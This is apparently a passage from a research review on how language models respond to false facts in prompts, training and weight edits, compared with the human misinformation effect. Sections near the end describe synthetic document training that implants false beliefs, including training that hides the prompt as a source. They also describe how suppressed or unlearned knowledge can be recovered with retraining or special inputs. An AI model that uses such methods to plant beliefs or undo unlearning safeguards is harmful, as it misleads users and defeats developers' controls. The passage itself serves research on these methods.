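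The result was less clear when the researchers replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The question alone raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%. When they also strengthened the heads, the false answer almost disappeared, but about a third of the remaining answers were neither the true answer nor the false one. The false statement may have weakened the true answers, or the intervention may have disrupted the calculation, and these counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

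The method also worked poorly on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22% at best.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some heads, called "memory heads", promote what the model learned, while others, called "context heads", promote what the prompt says. Removing heads of one kind shifted answers towards the other source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can favour either source, depending on the form of the false information. They gave a Gemma model with about two billion weights either a single false sentence about a capital or a fluent passage arguing for the same false claim. Removing one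 head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false capital by 13 percentage points after the single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points after the passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

The effects of removing several heads were not additive either. After a false passage, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the one head whose removal helped most, and to 0.24 with three heads removed, but fell back to 0.14 with ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, so a later head that had been promoting the false answer may start promoting the true one.

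To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues ran the model twice on the same prompt. They saved the outputs of a few chosen heads from the first run and added scaled copies of those outputs in the second. The table gives the average percentage of true answers across six kinds of fact, including capitals and company founders.

| | Gemma | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No false information | 78.1 | 82.5 |
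| False passage | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False passage, with an instruction to answer from memory | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| False passage, with the two-run method | 73.4 | 83.0 |

This is the best evidence that the learned answer remains recoverable while the false passage is in the prompt. Li and colleagues chose the heads using four examples, all about capitals, yet the method also recovered authors and athletes' sports. The method can't have supplied those answers, so they must have come from the model. But like a good retrieval cue for a person, the method could work either by weakening the false answer or by undoing suppression of the true one.

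Li and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model in which one head both recalls facts and copies from the prompt. It gives the learned answer when:

- e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

C₂ sets how much attention the head pays to the subject, here Poland, and C₄ sets how strongly it then promotes the learned answer. C₁ and C₃ do the same for the false statement. The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that ordinary training can produce such a head.

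The inequality describes a competition, but the model also implies some suppression. A head's attention to all the positions in a prompt adds up to 1, so attention to the false statement leaves less for Poland. If the two attract equal attention, the learned answer gets at most half of the head's support. In Ayers and Reder's activation model of human memory, two links similarly share a fixed amount of activation. A real model has hundreds of heads and may have other routes to the same fact, so the loss could be much smaller.

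### When the answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 31 of their models, using 500 prompts about capitals for each prompt version. After each layer, they subtracted the log-probability of the true capital from that of the false one. In every family of models, a decisive gap appeared only in the second half of the network.

A late separation between the logits for London and Warsaw fits competition better than early erasure of the true answer. But the gap between the logits can't distinguish pure competition from suppression, because it widens by the same amount whether London's logit rises by three points or Warsaw's falls by three.

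The logit lens can also miss information in a form it does not decode. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. They note other research suggesting that the method is unreliable for larger models.

A model can rank an answer first in its middle layers and still output a different one. *CoRect* (2026) examined 500 wrong answers and found that the correct answer had ranked first at some layer in 282 cases. In 128 of those, it stayed first until the last layer. The paper calls this "parametric suppression", but a correct answer can lose its lead simply because another answer gains more. The paper acknowledges that some of the changes in rank may be legitimate steps in the model's reasoning.

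### Names and pictures

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, provide the strongest evidence for suppression. They tested seven models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false written claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question about a subject that was either named or shown in a picture. They used only facts that the model could recall from the name and from the picture when there was no false claim.

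Most of the models gave the learned answer more often when given a picture than when given a name. The largest difference was for building locations in Gemma-3-12B, which gave the learned country 2% of the time when the building was named and 83% of the time when it was pictured. The difference was much smaller in some models and for some kinds of fact, and it almost vanished in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

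To explain the difference, Paraselli and colleagues intervened in three of the smaller models. They first switched off five consecutive feed-forward layers at the position of the name or picture. For pictures, this moved the models towards the false answer, so those layers had been supporting the learned one. It had much less effect for names.

The feed-forward layers might just contribute less when the subject is a name. To test this, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false claim. The models then shifted strongly towards the learned answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers restored the feed-forward outputs from the ordinary run, in which the name could attend to the claim. The false claim therefore worked largely by changing the feed-forward layers' output. The same test had little effect for pictures.

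Paraselli and colleagues think timing explains the difference. A model needs more layers to identify the Eiffel Tower from a picture than from its name. By the time it can connect the picture with the false claim, the feed-forward layers have already added stored facts about the tower. To test this, the researchers took the model's representation of the picture from a late layer and fed it into the first layer. The share of learned answers fell nearly to the level for names.

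They conclude that a false claim about a named subject suppresses recall of the learned fact. In most of these tests, however, they measured a difference between two answers:

- margin = log-probability of the learned answer − log-probability of the false answer

This margin has the same weakness as the standard test, because it falls whether the learned answer gets weaker or the false one gets stronger. The feed-forward layers might have been adding "Tokyo" instead of leaving out "Paris". The result of switching them off makes this less likely, because if they had been promoting the false answer for named subjects, the margin should have clearly risen. They could still have been supporting both answers about equally.

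A direct test, equivalent to McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, would compare the model's learned answer with one that the prompt doesn't mention, both with and without the false claim. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the control condition, without a false claim, but no published study appears to have combined it with the misled condition.

Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models ignored the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases after reading a passage, even an irrelevant one. An irrelevant passage offers no false answer to compete with the true one, so this looks like suppression. But the passage may also act as a cue to answer only from the text. ChatGPT's many "uncertain" replies in Xie and colleagues' experiment fit that explanation.

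### Competition between statements in the same prompt

A prompt can also contain statements that conflict with one another. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used such prompts to compare 39 models with people in the classic experiments on interference. The prompts assigned values to 46 categories and then kept changing them. For example, "visual art" might begin as "impressionism" and later become "baroque". The model then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category.

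The conflict was between two values in the prompt, not between the prompt and what the model had learned in training. Only the prompt gave the model a basis for associating visual art with impressionism.

With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% accuracy on both the first value and the latest. With 300, they recalled the first value correctly 25% of the time and the latest 3%. Across the full range of list lengths, all 39 models had more trouble with the latest value, and the average difference was large (1.73 standard deviations). Earlier statements therefore disrupted memory for later ones more than the reverse. People usually show the opposite pattern, at least when they are tested soon after learning pairs of items.

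The comparison with people is loose. Chattaraj and Raj tested no human participants, and they note that after long prior learning, earlier material can interfere more than later material in people too. A category that has already had 299 values may be such a case. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) cite human experiments in which performance levels off as earlier material accumulates. In their own tests, models' accuracy on the latest value kept falling towards zero, and telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

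The mistakes suggest that models select the wrong item from the prompt. When Chattaraj and Raj asked for the latest value, 56% of the errors were other values from the same category, and fewer than 1% were values that weren't in the prompt. In most of the other errors, the model gave no value.

The difference varied greatly between models. On a scale that runs to about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. The individual scores call for some caution, because GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1 even though GPT-5's accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. Larger models were better at recalling the first value but not significantly better at recalling the latest.

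Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early statements have an advantage because every later token can attend to them. They did not test this explanation, and it can't apply to facts learned in training, which have no position in the prompt. In the experiments on capitals, a false sentence in the prompt often displaced an older fact from training. Whether earlier or later information prevails therefore depends on where the model got it.

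The models in this study made few mistakes of either kind when each category had only three values. A typical misinformation experiment has just two details, one true and one false, so the advantage of earlier statements may not apply to a prompt that states a fact once and contradicts it once.

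## Does a model confuse its sources or defer to the prompt?

When a model reads that London is the capital of Poland and then answers "London", either confusion or deference could produce the same wrong answer. In *confusion*, the model does not distinguish information in the prompt from what it learned in training. In *deference*, it does distinguish them but follows the prompt anyway, because its training or instructions favour the supplied text.

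A witness also defers if they remember the hammer but report the screwdriver because they trust the narrative. That witness has answered the wrong question, because the experimenter asked what they saw. But "What is the capital of Poland?" doesn't specify a source, and developers generally want models to use the documents people give them, so a model that defers to the prompt may be doing what its developers intended.

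The witness also has to remember where the screwdriver came from, whereas the false sentence is still in the model's context when it answers. The sources of what the model learned in training are harder to trace, because the weights contain no list of the training documents.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Deference | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the capital "according to the text", then "in fact" | London, then Warsaw | The same city both times |
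| Say that the text comes from an unreliable source | "Warsaw" more often | Little change |
| Tell the model to ignore the text | Warsaw | Still London |
| Ask where the answer came from | The text | The model's own knowledge, or a guess |

All four tests assume that the model learned "Warsaw" in the first place.

Telling the model to ignore the text is the counterpart of Lindsay's opposition method. A model that passes this test has separated its sources, but failure is weaker evidence of confusion in a model than in a person. Lindsay knew that people could withhold a detail once they recognised its source, because those in his easy condition did so. A model that fails may have confused its sources, or it may have registered that "London" came from the text and still output it because the instruction had little effect on the attention heads that copy the word.

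### The answer in the text and the answer in fact

Ideally, an experimenter would ask both questions about the same passage. Most studies have asked only one of them.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) gives models worked examples that follow a made-up rule, then asks for the real-world answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56%. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at learning from examples but worse at resisting misleading ones. These errors look like confusion, but a series of examples is also a strong hint about what kind of answer should come next, and the model may have followed that hint rather than the wording of the question.

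A model can also wrongly reject what the prompt says. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a Mistral model that had to answer from a short text saying that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. When asked who lives in Russia, it replied that Li Wei does not, because the name is Chinese. Deference to the prompt can't explain this answer, but it isn't clearly source confusion either, since the model gave a reason for rejecting the text.

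Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, came closer to asking both questions. They asked six models with 8 to 32 billion weights about facts that depend on a date, a place or a particular person. For example, they might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 and supply a passage that correctly gives the figure for 2016. When the models had answered a question correctly without a passage, they switched to the passage's answer 29.3% of the time.

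For a sample of 200 questions, the researchers also asked the models, in a separate request, whether the passage applied to the question. Models gave the passage's answer 66% of the time when they wrongly classified it as relevant, and 20% of the time when they correctly classified it as irrelevant. Deference does not explain this 20% well, because there is no reason for a model to defer to a passage it classifies as irrelevant.

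But one model accounts for much of the figure. OLMo-2-13B gave the passage's answer 62% of the time even after judging the passage irrelevant, while the other five averaged about 12%. The models also judged relevance in a separate request, so they may not have checked the date when they answered. Their error resembles that of Smołka and Rubínová's participants, who remembered a real university building but placed it in the wrong mission.

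### Telling the model to ignore the passage

Jeripity Venkata's experiment is the closest equivalent to the opposition method. When told to answer from their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped following the false sentence, so they had mostly been deferring to the prompt. DeepSeek V3 still followed it most of the time, which could be because it confused its sources or had poor control over its own answer.

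*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. When a user or document asserted a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode kept its correct answer 45.3% of the time under neutral instructions, 56.5% when told to rely only on its own knowledge, and 33.2% when told to rely only on the user. The model could therefore act on the difference between its own knowledge and someone else's claim, but not reliably.

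Training helped more than instructions did. In its non-reasoning mode, the same model kept only 18% of its correct answers before training and 67% after researchers trained it on examples with correct, incorrect and conflicting assertions. But it also became less likely to accept a correct assertion when its own answer was wrong, doing so 65% of the time, down from 92%. The model had given the correct answers unaided, so it hadn't abandoned them because of a gap in its knowledge, and training changed how readily it gave them up.

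Instructions to disregard something can also fail when the prompt doesn't contradict a learned fact. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which models grading other texts moved towards scores that someone else had supposedly given. Telling the models to disregard those scores did not remove the effect. The paper also cites a counter-example from Lee and colleagues, in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer.

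*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests whether three small models would decline to answer after reading a misleading passage. When they did answer, they gave the planted name 59.6% of the time, another wrong answer 36.2% of the time and the true answer 4.3% of the time. These figures are poor evidence of confusion because the models may never have learned the answers in training. They could answer many of the questions when given the correct passage, but that only required reading it.

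Wang and colleagues had more success when they told models to use only text that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the passage was about the wrong year, place or person, the models abstained 78% of the time, up from 12%, and gave the passage's answer 15% of the time, down from 29%. Many of the original errors therefore came from not checking whether the passage applied, which the models could often do when told to. Lindsay and Johnson found a similar effect in people, who accepted fewer suggested objects when they were asked about the source.

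An older experiment used the same logic with the roles of memory and text reversed. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that models had answered wrongly from memory, then supplied real documents containing the correct answers. The models almost never repeated their wrong answers. Llama 2 7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the set of questions.

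The researchers then added each model's own wrong answer below the document, after the words "Unrelated text". For example, one question asked which radio station besides BBC Radio 5 would broadcast a game. The document named 5 Live Sports Extra, and the added line contained only the model's earlier answer, "talkSPORT". With these lines added, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 6.6% to 12.5% of cases.

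Deference should have had the opposite effect, since the prompt told the model to use the document and labelled the extra line as unrelated. Kortukov and colleagues attribute the result to a *parametric bias*, in which an answer the model already favours interferes with its reading of a text that contains that answer. This may be right, but their comparison prompts had no extra line. A model might also copy a plausible answer that it had never given before, in which case the weights would have less influence than they seem to.

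### Does the source's credibility matter?

Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) drew on research into the misinformation effect in people for their paper *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*. They gave three models false statements such as "water itself is highly toxic". ChatGPT's accuracy on direct questions about these statements fell from over 95% to 33%. Its accuracy on more distantly related questions, such as whether life started in water, fell to 53%.

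The researchers wrote each falsehood as a Twitter post, a blog, a news report and a research paper. All three models became less accurate as the format became more credible. A research paper differs from a tweet in its wording and probably its detail as well as its credibility, so the models may not have been trusting an authority as a witness would. Augenstein describes later work with real documents in which fact-checking articles strongly influenced models, perhaps because their language is direct and assertive. In that work, references to outside sources had little to do with a document's influence.

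Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed this problem by changing only the name of the source. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to a government body, a newspaper, a named individual or a social media user. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, so the models evidently used the labels.

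But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, although repetition adds no new evidence. Trust in authority can't explain that. The reversal is closer to Ayers and Reder's activation model, in which a detail becomes more available each time a person encounters it. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model tended to follow one source but named the other as more credible when asked directly.

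Schuster and colleagues used invented facts so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Li and colleagues tested claims that conflicted with what models had learned, and labelled each claim with a source. They ran 27 models on two sets of questions, and in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, a claim had more influence when the prompt attributed it to a document than to the user. The difference almost disappeared when GPT-4o had tailored the claims to the question, so persuasive wording can nearly cancel the label's effect.

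If deference comes from training as an assistant, that training should make models rely less on their own knowledge. Li and colleagues found mixed results when they estimated what share of each model's reliance was on its own knowledge, as opposed to claims from users and documents. On commonsense questions, Qwen3-8B's share fell from 49% before assistant training to 31% afterwards in its non-reasoning mode. On maths problems, Llama 3 70B's share rose from 11% to 47%. A model can learn to follow its prompt without assistant training, since training to predict text already rewards consistency with what came before.

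Neither study told the models that a source was unreliable. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model used unreliable evidence in its answers, but its confidence didn't reflect that the evidence was unreliable. Jeripity Venkata warned models that the document might contain errors but, in the same instruction, told them to use their own knowledge, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

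### Asking where the answer came from

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide the most direct evidence for deference in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put false facts into a section of the prompt labelled as facts, then gave Qwen3-8B tasks that depended on them. For example, they told the model that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked it to plan a trip to Canada's capital. They used a second model to check whether the answer used the false fact and whether the answer or the reasoning named the prompt as its source.

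When Qwen3-8B used a false fact in these tasks, it almost always cited the source. In a separate comparison on 80 facts, it used the false fact 30% of the time and did so without citing the prompt 8% of the time. A labeled list of facts is easy to cite, though, and a sentence in the middle of a long document may be harder.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens that translates a middle layer's activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact, which suggests that the model had detected the falsehood. However, during this measurement Qwen3-8B was reading answers from a version that the researchers had trained to accept the false facts, rather than its own answers. They found a similar result when the model read only the prompt.

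They had trained that version on hundreds of thousands of documents about roughly 1,000 facts, nearly all false. Each document came after a prompt that stated a fact, and treated that fact as true. The trained model then often presented new false facts as its own knowledge. When the prompt said that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, the model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". Words for falsehood also dropped to about the same level as for true facts.

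This resembles the behaviour of a witness who sincerely remembers seeing the screwdriver, but it may be a product of training. The researchers had removed every mention of the prompt's label from the training documents, so the model had practised using facts without naming their source. In a second stage of training, they penalised it for naming the prompt, and they acknowledge that this may have changed what it mentions without changing what it believes. The lens can't settle the matter, because it tests for signs that the model considers a fact false, and a model could accept a fact as true and still be able to say that it came from the prompt.

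A more general problem with reading beliefs from a model's activity is that the internal pattern separating factual from non-factual answers can reverse during a conversation, as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found. After a conversation about consciousness, Gemma 3 27B showed this reversal on questions about that topic but still got 95% of general factual questions right. Sutradhar and Roger fitted their lens to the untrained model, so the drop in words for falsehood in the trained model could partly reflect a change in how it represents falsehood.

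A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to train to stop naming its source. It came to use the false facts roughly 90% of the time, but it used them without naming the prompt at most 20% of the time.

### Telling its own words from the user's

In psychology, *reality monitoring* means judging whether a memory comes from something a person perceived or imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of this ability for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. On some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. On others, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. It then had to classify the second word as external or its own and report its confidence.

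When all of this happened in a single turn, the models identified their own words 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because they had just written those words in the same response. They did worse on supplied words, mainly because they sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied. In those cases, the model is arguably right to call the word its own.

In the delayed version, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about the source. Their accuracy fell to 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied ones (chance was 50%). Ranjan and colleagues think supplied words may have an advantage because perceived items leave richer detail, as in Johnson's theory of human source monitoring.

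Without feedback, the models called 76% of the supplied words external, but also 62% of their own. This suggests that most of the apparent advantage simply reflects a tendency to answer "external". In their own analysis, the researchers found that most models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception.

In another condition, the models were told after each response whether it was correct. Accuracy became almost equal for supplied words (56.5%) and their own (56.7%), but the average stayed at about 57%. Feedback removed the bias without improving the models' overall ability to tell the sources apart. It also made copying errors more common.

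The average doesn't show how much the models differed. In the shorter sessions, Llama 3.3 70B became better at separating the sources, but its confidence came to predict whether it was right worse than chance would. Gemma 3 12B began to swap the labels, calling its own words external and the user's words its own. A model must be able to tell the two kinds of words apart to swap their labels consistently, so a wrong answer about the source doesn't always mean that the model lacks the information.

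People who take similar tests score well above chance but far from perfectly, and they tend to mistake words they imagined for words they perceived. The models did better than people in a single turn and worse after the delay. Ranjan and colleagues call the comparison qualitative because the human studies had different designs and numbers of trials. The delay also differs for a model because the earlier words normally remain in its context. However, the researchers left the context length at the software's default, and a session that exceeded it would have lost the earliest pairs.

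This experiment tests whether a model can identify which side of a conversation produced a word. The words from both sides are in the transcript, whereas in the example about Poland, "London" is in the prompt and "Warsaw" is only in the weights. A model could therefore do perfectly on one task and fail the other. The experiment is more directly relevant when a model's earlier answer is still in the conversation, or when an agent rereads its own notes.

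### When "source confusion" explains something

Source confusion doesn't explain an error if the error is the only evidence for it. In people, the idea also correctly predicted a different result. When Lindsay made the narrative easier to tell apart from the slides, people reported fewer false details, even though they should have remembered those details better.

An equivalent experiment on a model would keep the false sentence the same and vary how obvious its origin is, for example by marking every line of the retrieved text. If the model confuses its sources, it should give the false answer less often when the origin is clearer, but be just as able to repeat the sentence when asked. Researchers would also need to look for an internal signal of where an answer came from, and check that changing this signal changes the source the model reports.

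In one sense, a model may choose a word without taking account of its source. The copied "London" and the recalled "Warsaw" feed into the same running total, and the final logits record only how strongly the model favours each word, not where the word came from. The total may still carry information about the source in some other form. This resembles Johnson's view that memories have no source labels and that people work out the origin when they need it. If asked, a model that has just answered "London" can likewise look back at the prompt and find the sentence the word came from.

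It would therefore be useful to ask the model where its answers came from, as well as telling it to ignore the text. DeepSeek V3 often kept following false sentences after that instruction. If it could also identify the document as the source of its answers, the problem would be a failure to act on the source rather than to identify it.

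## False facts written into weights or stored notes

Training a model on a false sentence changes its weights, whereas putting the sentence in a prompt does not, so training could overwrite the true fact with the false one. The same is possible in an *agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and may keep written notes between sessions. An agent can delete "Warsaw" from its notes and write "London" instead.

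### What training on a false fact changes

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable:

- new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Its slope is how fast the error grows as the weight increases. This rule gives the actual token's logit an upward push of 1 minus that token's probability, and every other token's logit a downward push equal to that token's probability.

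In the earlier example with invented logits, the model gave Warsaw a probability of 96.5%, and London and Madrid just under 2% each. Training on "The capital of Poland is London" would directly weaken the old answer, because it would push London's logit up by 0.98 and Warsaw's down by 0.96, but Madrid's down by only 0.02.

A language model's weights have no single slot for the capital of Poland. Training the model to output "London" may alter the weights that supply "Warsaw", strengthen other weights that supply "London", or create a signal that keeps "Warsaw" from reaching the output. The output is "London" in all of these cases, so it doesn't show that the old fact is gone.

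Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) measured how long false facts last in an early study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. They trained a Google model with eight billion weights on an ordinary instruction-following task and mixed in absurd claims, such as that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. After training on 200 phrasings of a claim, the model could still supply its odd keywords 10,000 training steps later without seeing the claim again. It forgot sensible sentences with the same keywords much sooner.

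The claims also affected the model's answers to unrelated prompts. After training on the claim about mammals, the model used the number 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled.

Sun and colleagues found almost no overlap between the weight changes from the false claims and those from the ordinary task. The cosine similarity was 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. This doesn't show whether the model stored the claims alongside the true facts they contradicted, because the comparison was with the ordinary task, not with those facts.

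### How firmly the false fact holds

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models treat an implanted fact like one they learned normally. They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The first two were a persuasive prompt and a direct edit of selected weights. In the third, *synthetic document training*, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the false fact were true.

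Models given the prompt or the documents used most of the false facts in related tasks, such as programming a smart oven. The direct edits did poorly throughout. Only the facts from the documents usually held up when the researchers challenged them. In one challenge, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly, whereas a similar explanation that Oeberst and Blank gave their participants made the misinformation effect disappear.

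Failure to bring back the original fact is weak evidence that it is gone, even though the result looks like replacement. Some of the models' answers suggest that the original survived. A model trained on the cake claim mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then settled on 450°F, although the false documents may have mentioned the old advice. Clearer evidence comes from a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

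Slocum and colleagues also used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. After the document training, the probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the originals as false. This reversal doesn't show that the original facts were erased, because the persuasive prompts produced much the same reversal, and a prompt can't erase anything from the weights.

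Sutradhar and Roger found a similar change with their lens, which they used to detect words such as "false" in a model's internal activity. When a model trained on one false fact processed other false facts, those words were frequent, but they were not frequent when it processed the false fact it was trained on. The training had evidently removed this sign of disagreement for that fact specifically, which could happen whether or not the model had lost the true fact.

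A model's earlier knowledge did affect how easily it learned a false fact. False answers usually became common after 2,000 to 10,000 training documents, but the least plausible facts needed more. Training worked better when the model had initially assigned the false answer a higher probability. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made little difference.

Training on false documents can also damage a model's knowledge of things the documents don't mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one form of this *reality drift*. They trained models on documents describing invented companies and products, and the models became more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. After training, Qwen3-14B assigned a 53% probability to the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* being real, up from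 3%.

The drift was smaller when they trained an earlier version of the model, from before its training as an assistant, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. The figure for the Tyrell Corporation was then 18%. If training on a false fact also damages the facts used as controls, the difference between misled and control facts will understate the harm.

### Answers and decisions

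A false fact can change a model's direct answers far more than the decisions that depend on them. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about several countries' capitals, with 1,000 statements per country. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one as the ending to a sentence 95.8% to 100% of the time.

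The models then played a game with eight city cards. They answered questions such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best fitted their answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital 99.4% of the time when asked directly, but its answers in the game led to the true capital on 88.4% of boards. If the false capital had replaced the true one, its answers should have led to the false card. If the model had lost both, they should have led to the true card on about one board in eight. Some link between the country and its real capital must have survived, though it may have been a general association, such as between France and Paris, rather than the fact that Paris is the capital.

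Correcting the answer did not always repair the damage. In one model, further training on the true capitals restored the preference for them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, compared with 88.4% for models given the same correction but no false training. Its answers to the game's questions had become nearly random. This result comes from three runs, and some other models lost their ability to play after the correction even without false training.

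Tian and Rizoiu found a different split, between a false story and its details, in models trained on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of the models' 36 answers, but only seven of those 15 included the number 183, the easiest detail to check.

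### Undoing an edit

Direct edits make it easier to look for a surviving original, because researchers know exactly which weights changed. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT alter feed-forward layers so that a model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a way to undo such edits without putting the original answers back.

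A trained *mask* set some of the edited weights to zero, at the same positions for every fact. It typically removed less than a tenth of the weights in an edited layer. On 1,700 facts not used to train it, the mask made the original answer more probable than the false one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the method.

This measure has the same weakness as the standard test, because the mask may only have weakened "krypton". But the researchers also checked the model's first choice among all possible tokens, and it matched the choice from before the edit in 60% to 78% of cases. The original answer was therefore usually strong enough to beat every other token. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original rather than overwrite it. The edits seem to work by adding a strong signal that attention heads in later layers pick up.

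Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered models' original answers without changing the edited weights. They trained 16 artificial input vectors on 1,000 edited facts and placed them before questions about 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model returned to its pre-edit first choice 80.07% of the time. With a sequence of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into the prompt, the rate was 49%.

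These vectors work like a general retrieval cue. They raised average accuracy even in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't establish that the stored fact is intact.

Some of the recovered answers may also be good guesses. Both teams used a collection of facts called CounterFact, in which the same answers recur. The 1,700 facts used to test the mask had only 204 different true answers. A mask or a set of vectors could raise its score by learning which answers are common for a given kind of question, without recovering a particular fact.

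### Relearning as a test of survival

Psychologists have a much older way to detect a memory that nobody can recall. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. He measured how much effort the earlier learning had saved him:

- savings = 1 − (effort to relearn ÷ effort to learn the first time)

Faster relearning of a list is evidence that some trace of it remained. If nothing had survived, relearning the list should have taken as much effort as learning it the first time.

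The same reasoning applies to *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to stop giving certain information, such as instructions for making a weapon. If brief retraining brings the information back, the model had probably not lost it. But retraining on a fact also teaches that fact, so researchers need to know how fast a model would learn it from scratch.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret returned within one to three training steps after several kinds of edit meant to suppress it. The same procedure took two steps on an unedited model. The speed alone is weak evidence that the secret survived without a comparison with a model that never learned it. The better evidence here is that a probe could still read the secret from the edited model with perfect accuracy.

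*UNO* (2025) makes the missing comparison for image-generating models, testing unlearned models against one retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. With celebrity faces, the unlearned models recovered the forgotten feature more readily than the retrained model learned it, so some information had survived. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model did. Whether fast relearning occurs therefore depends on the material.

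Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so they must have come from the weights. This is much stronger evidence that the facts survived unlearning than if the models had quickly relearned facts they were shown again.

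If retraining a model on one set of facts brings back another set it had forgotten, the retraining must have undone something that affected both. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress information without erasing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text could reverse the suppression if its sentences had the same form as the forgotten material, even when it was about different people or things, while text about the same people or things in a different form did not.

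A model can also appear to have forgotten something on every ordinary test while the knowledge remains recoverable. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced one model's accuracy from 78.9% to zero. Special prompts and attempts to get around its safeguards restored none of it, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

These experiments tried to remove facts, and most didn't teach the model a specific false answer instead. Training a model to say that Poland's capital is "London" might damage "Warsaw" more than training it to say nothing. But Deeb and Roger suggest that unlearning looks more robust on information learned in a recent, additional round of training than on information learned in the original training. A model learns a fact as common as Poland's capital in its original training, so that fact may be especially hard to remove.

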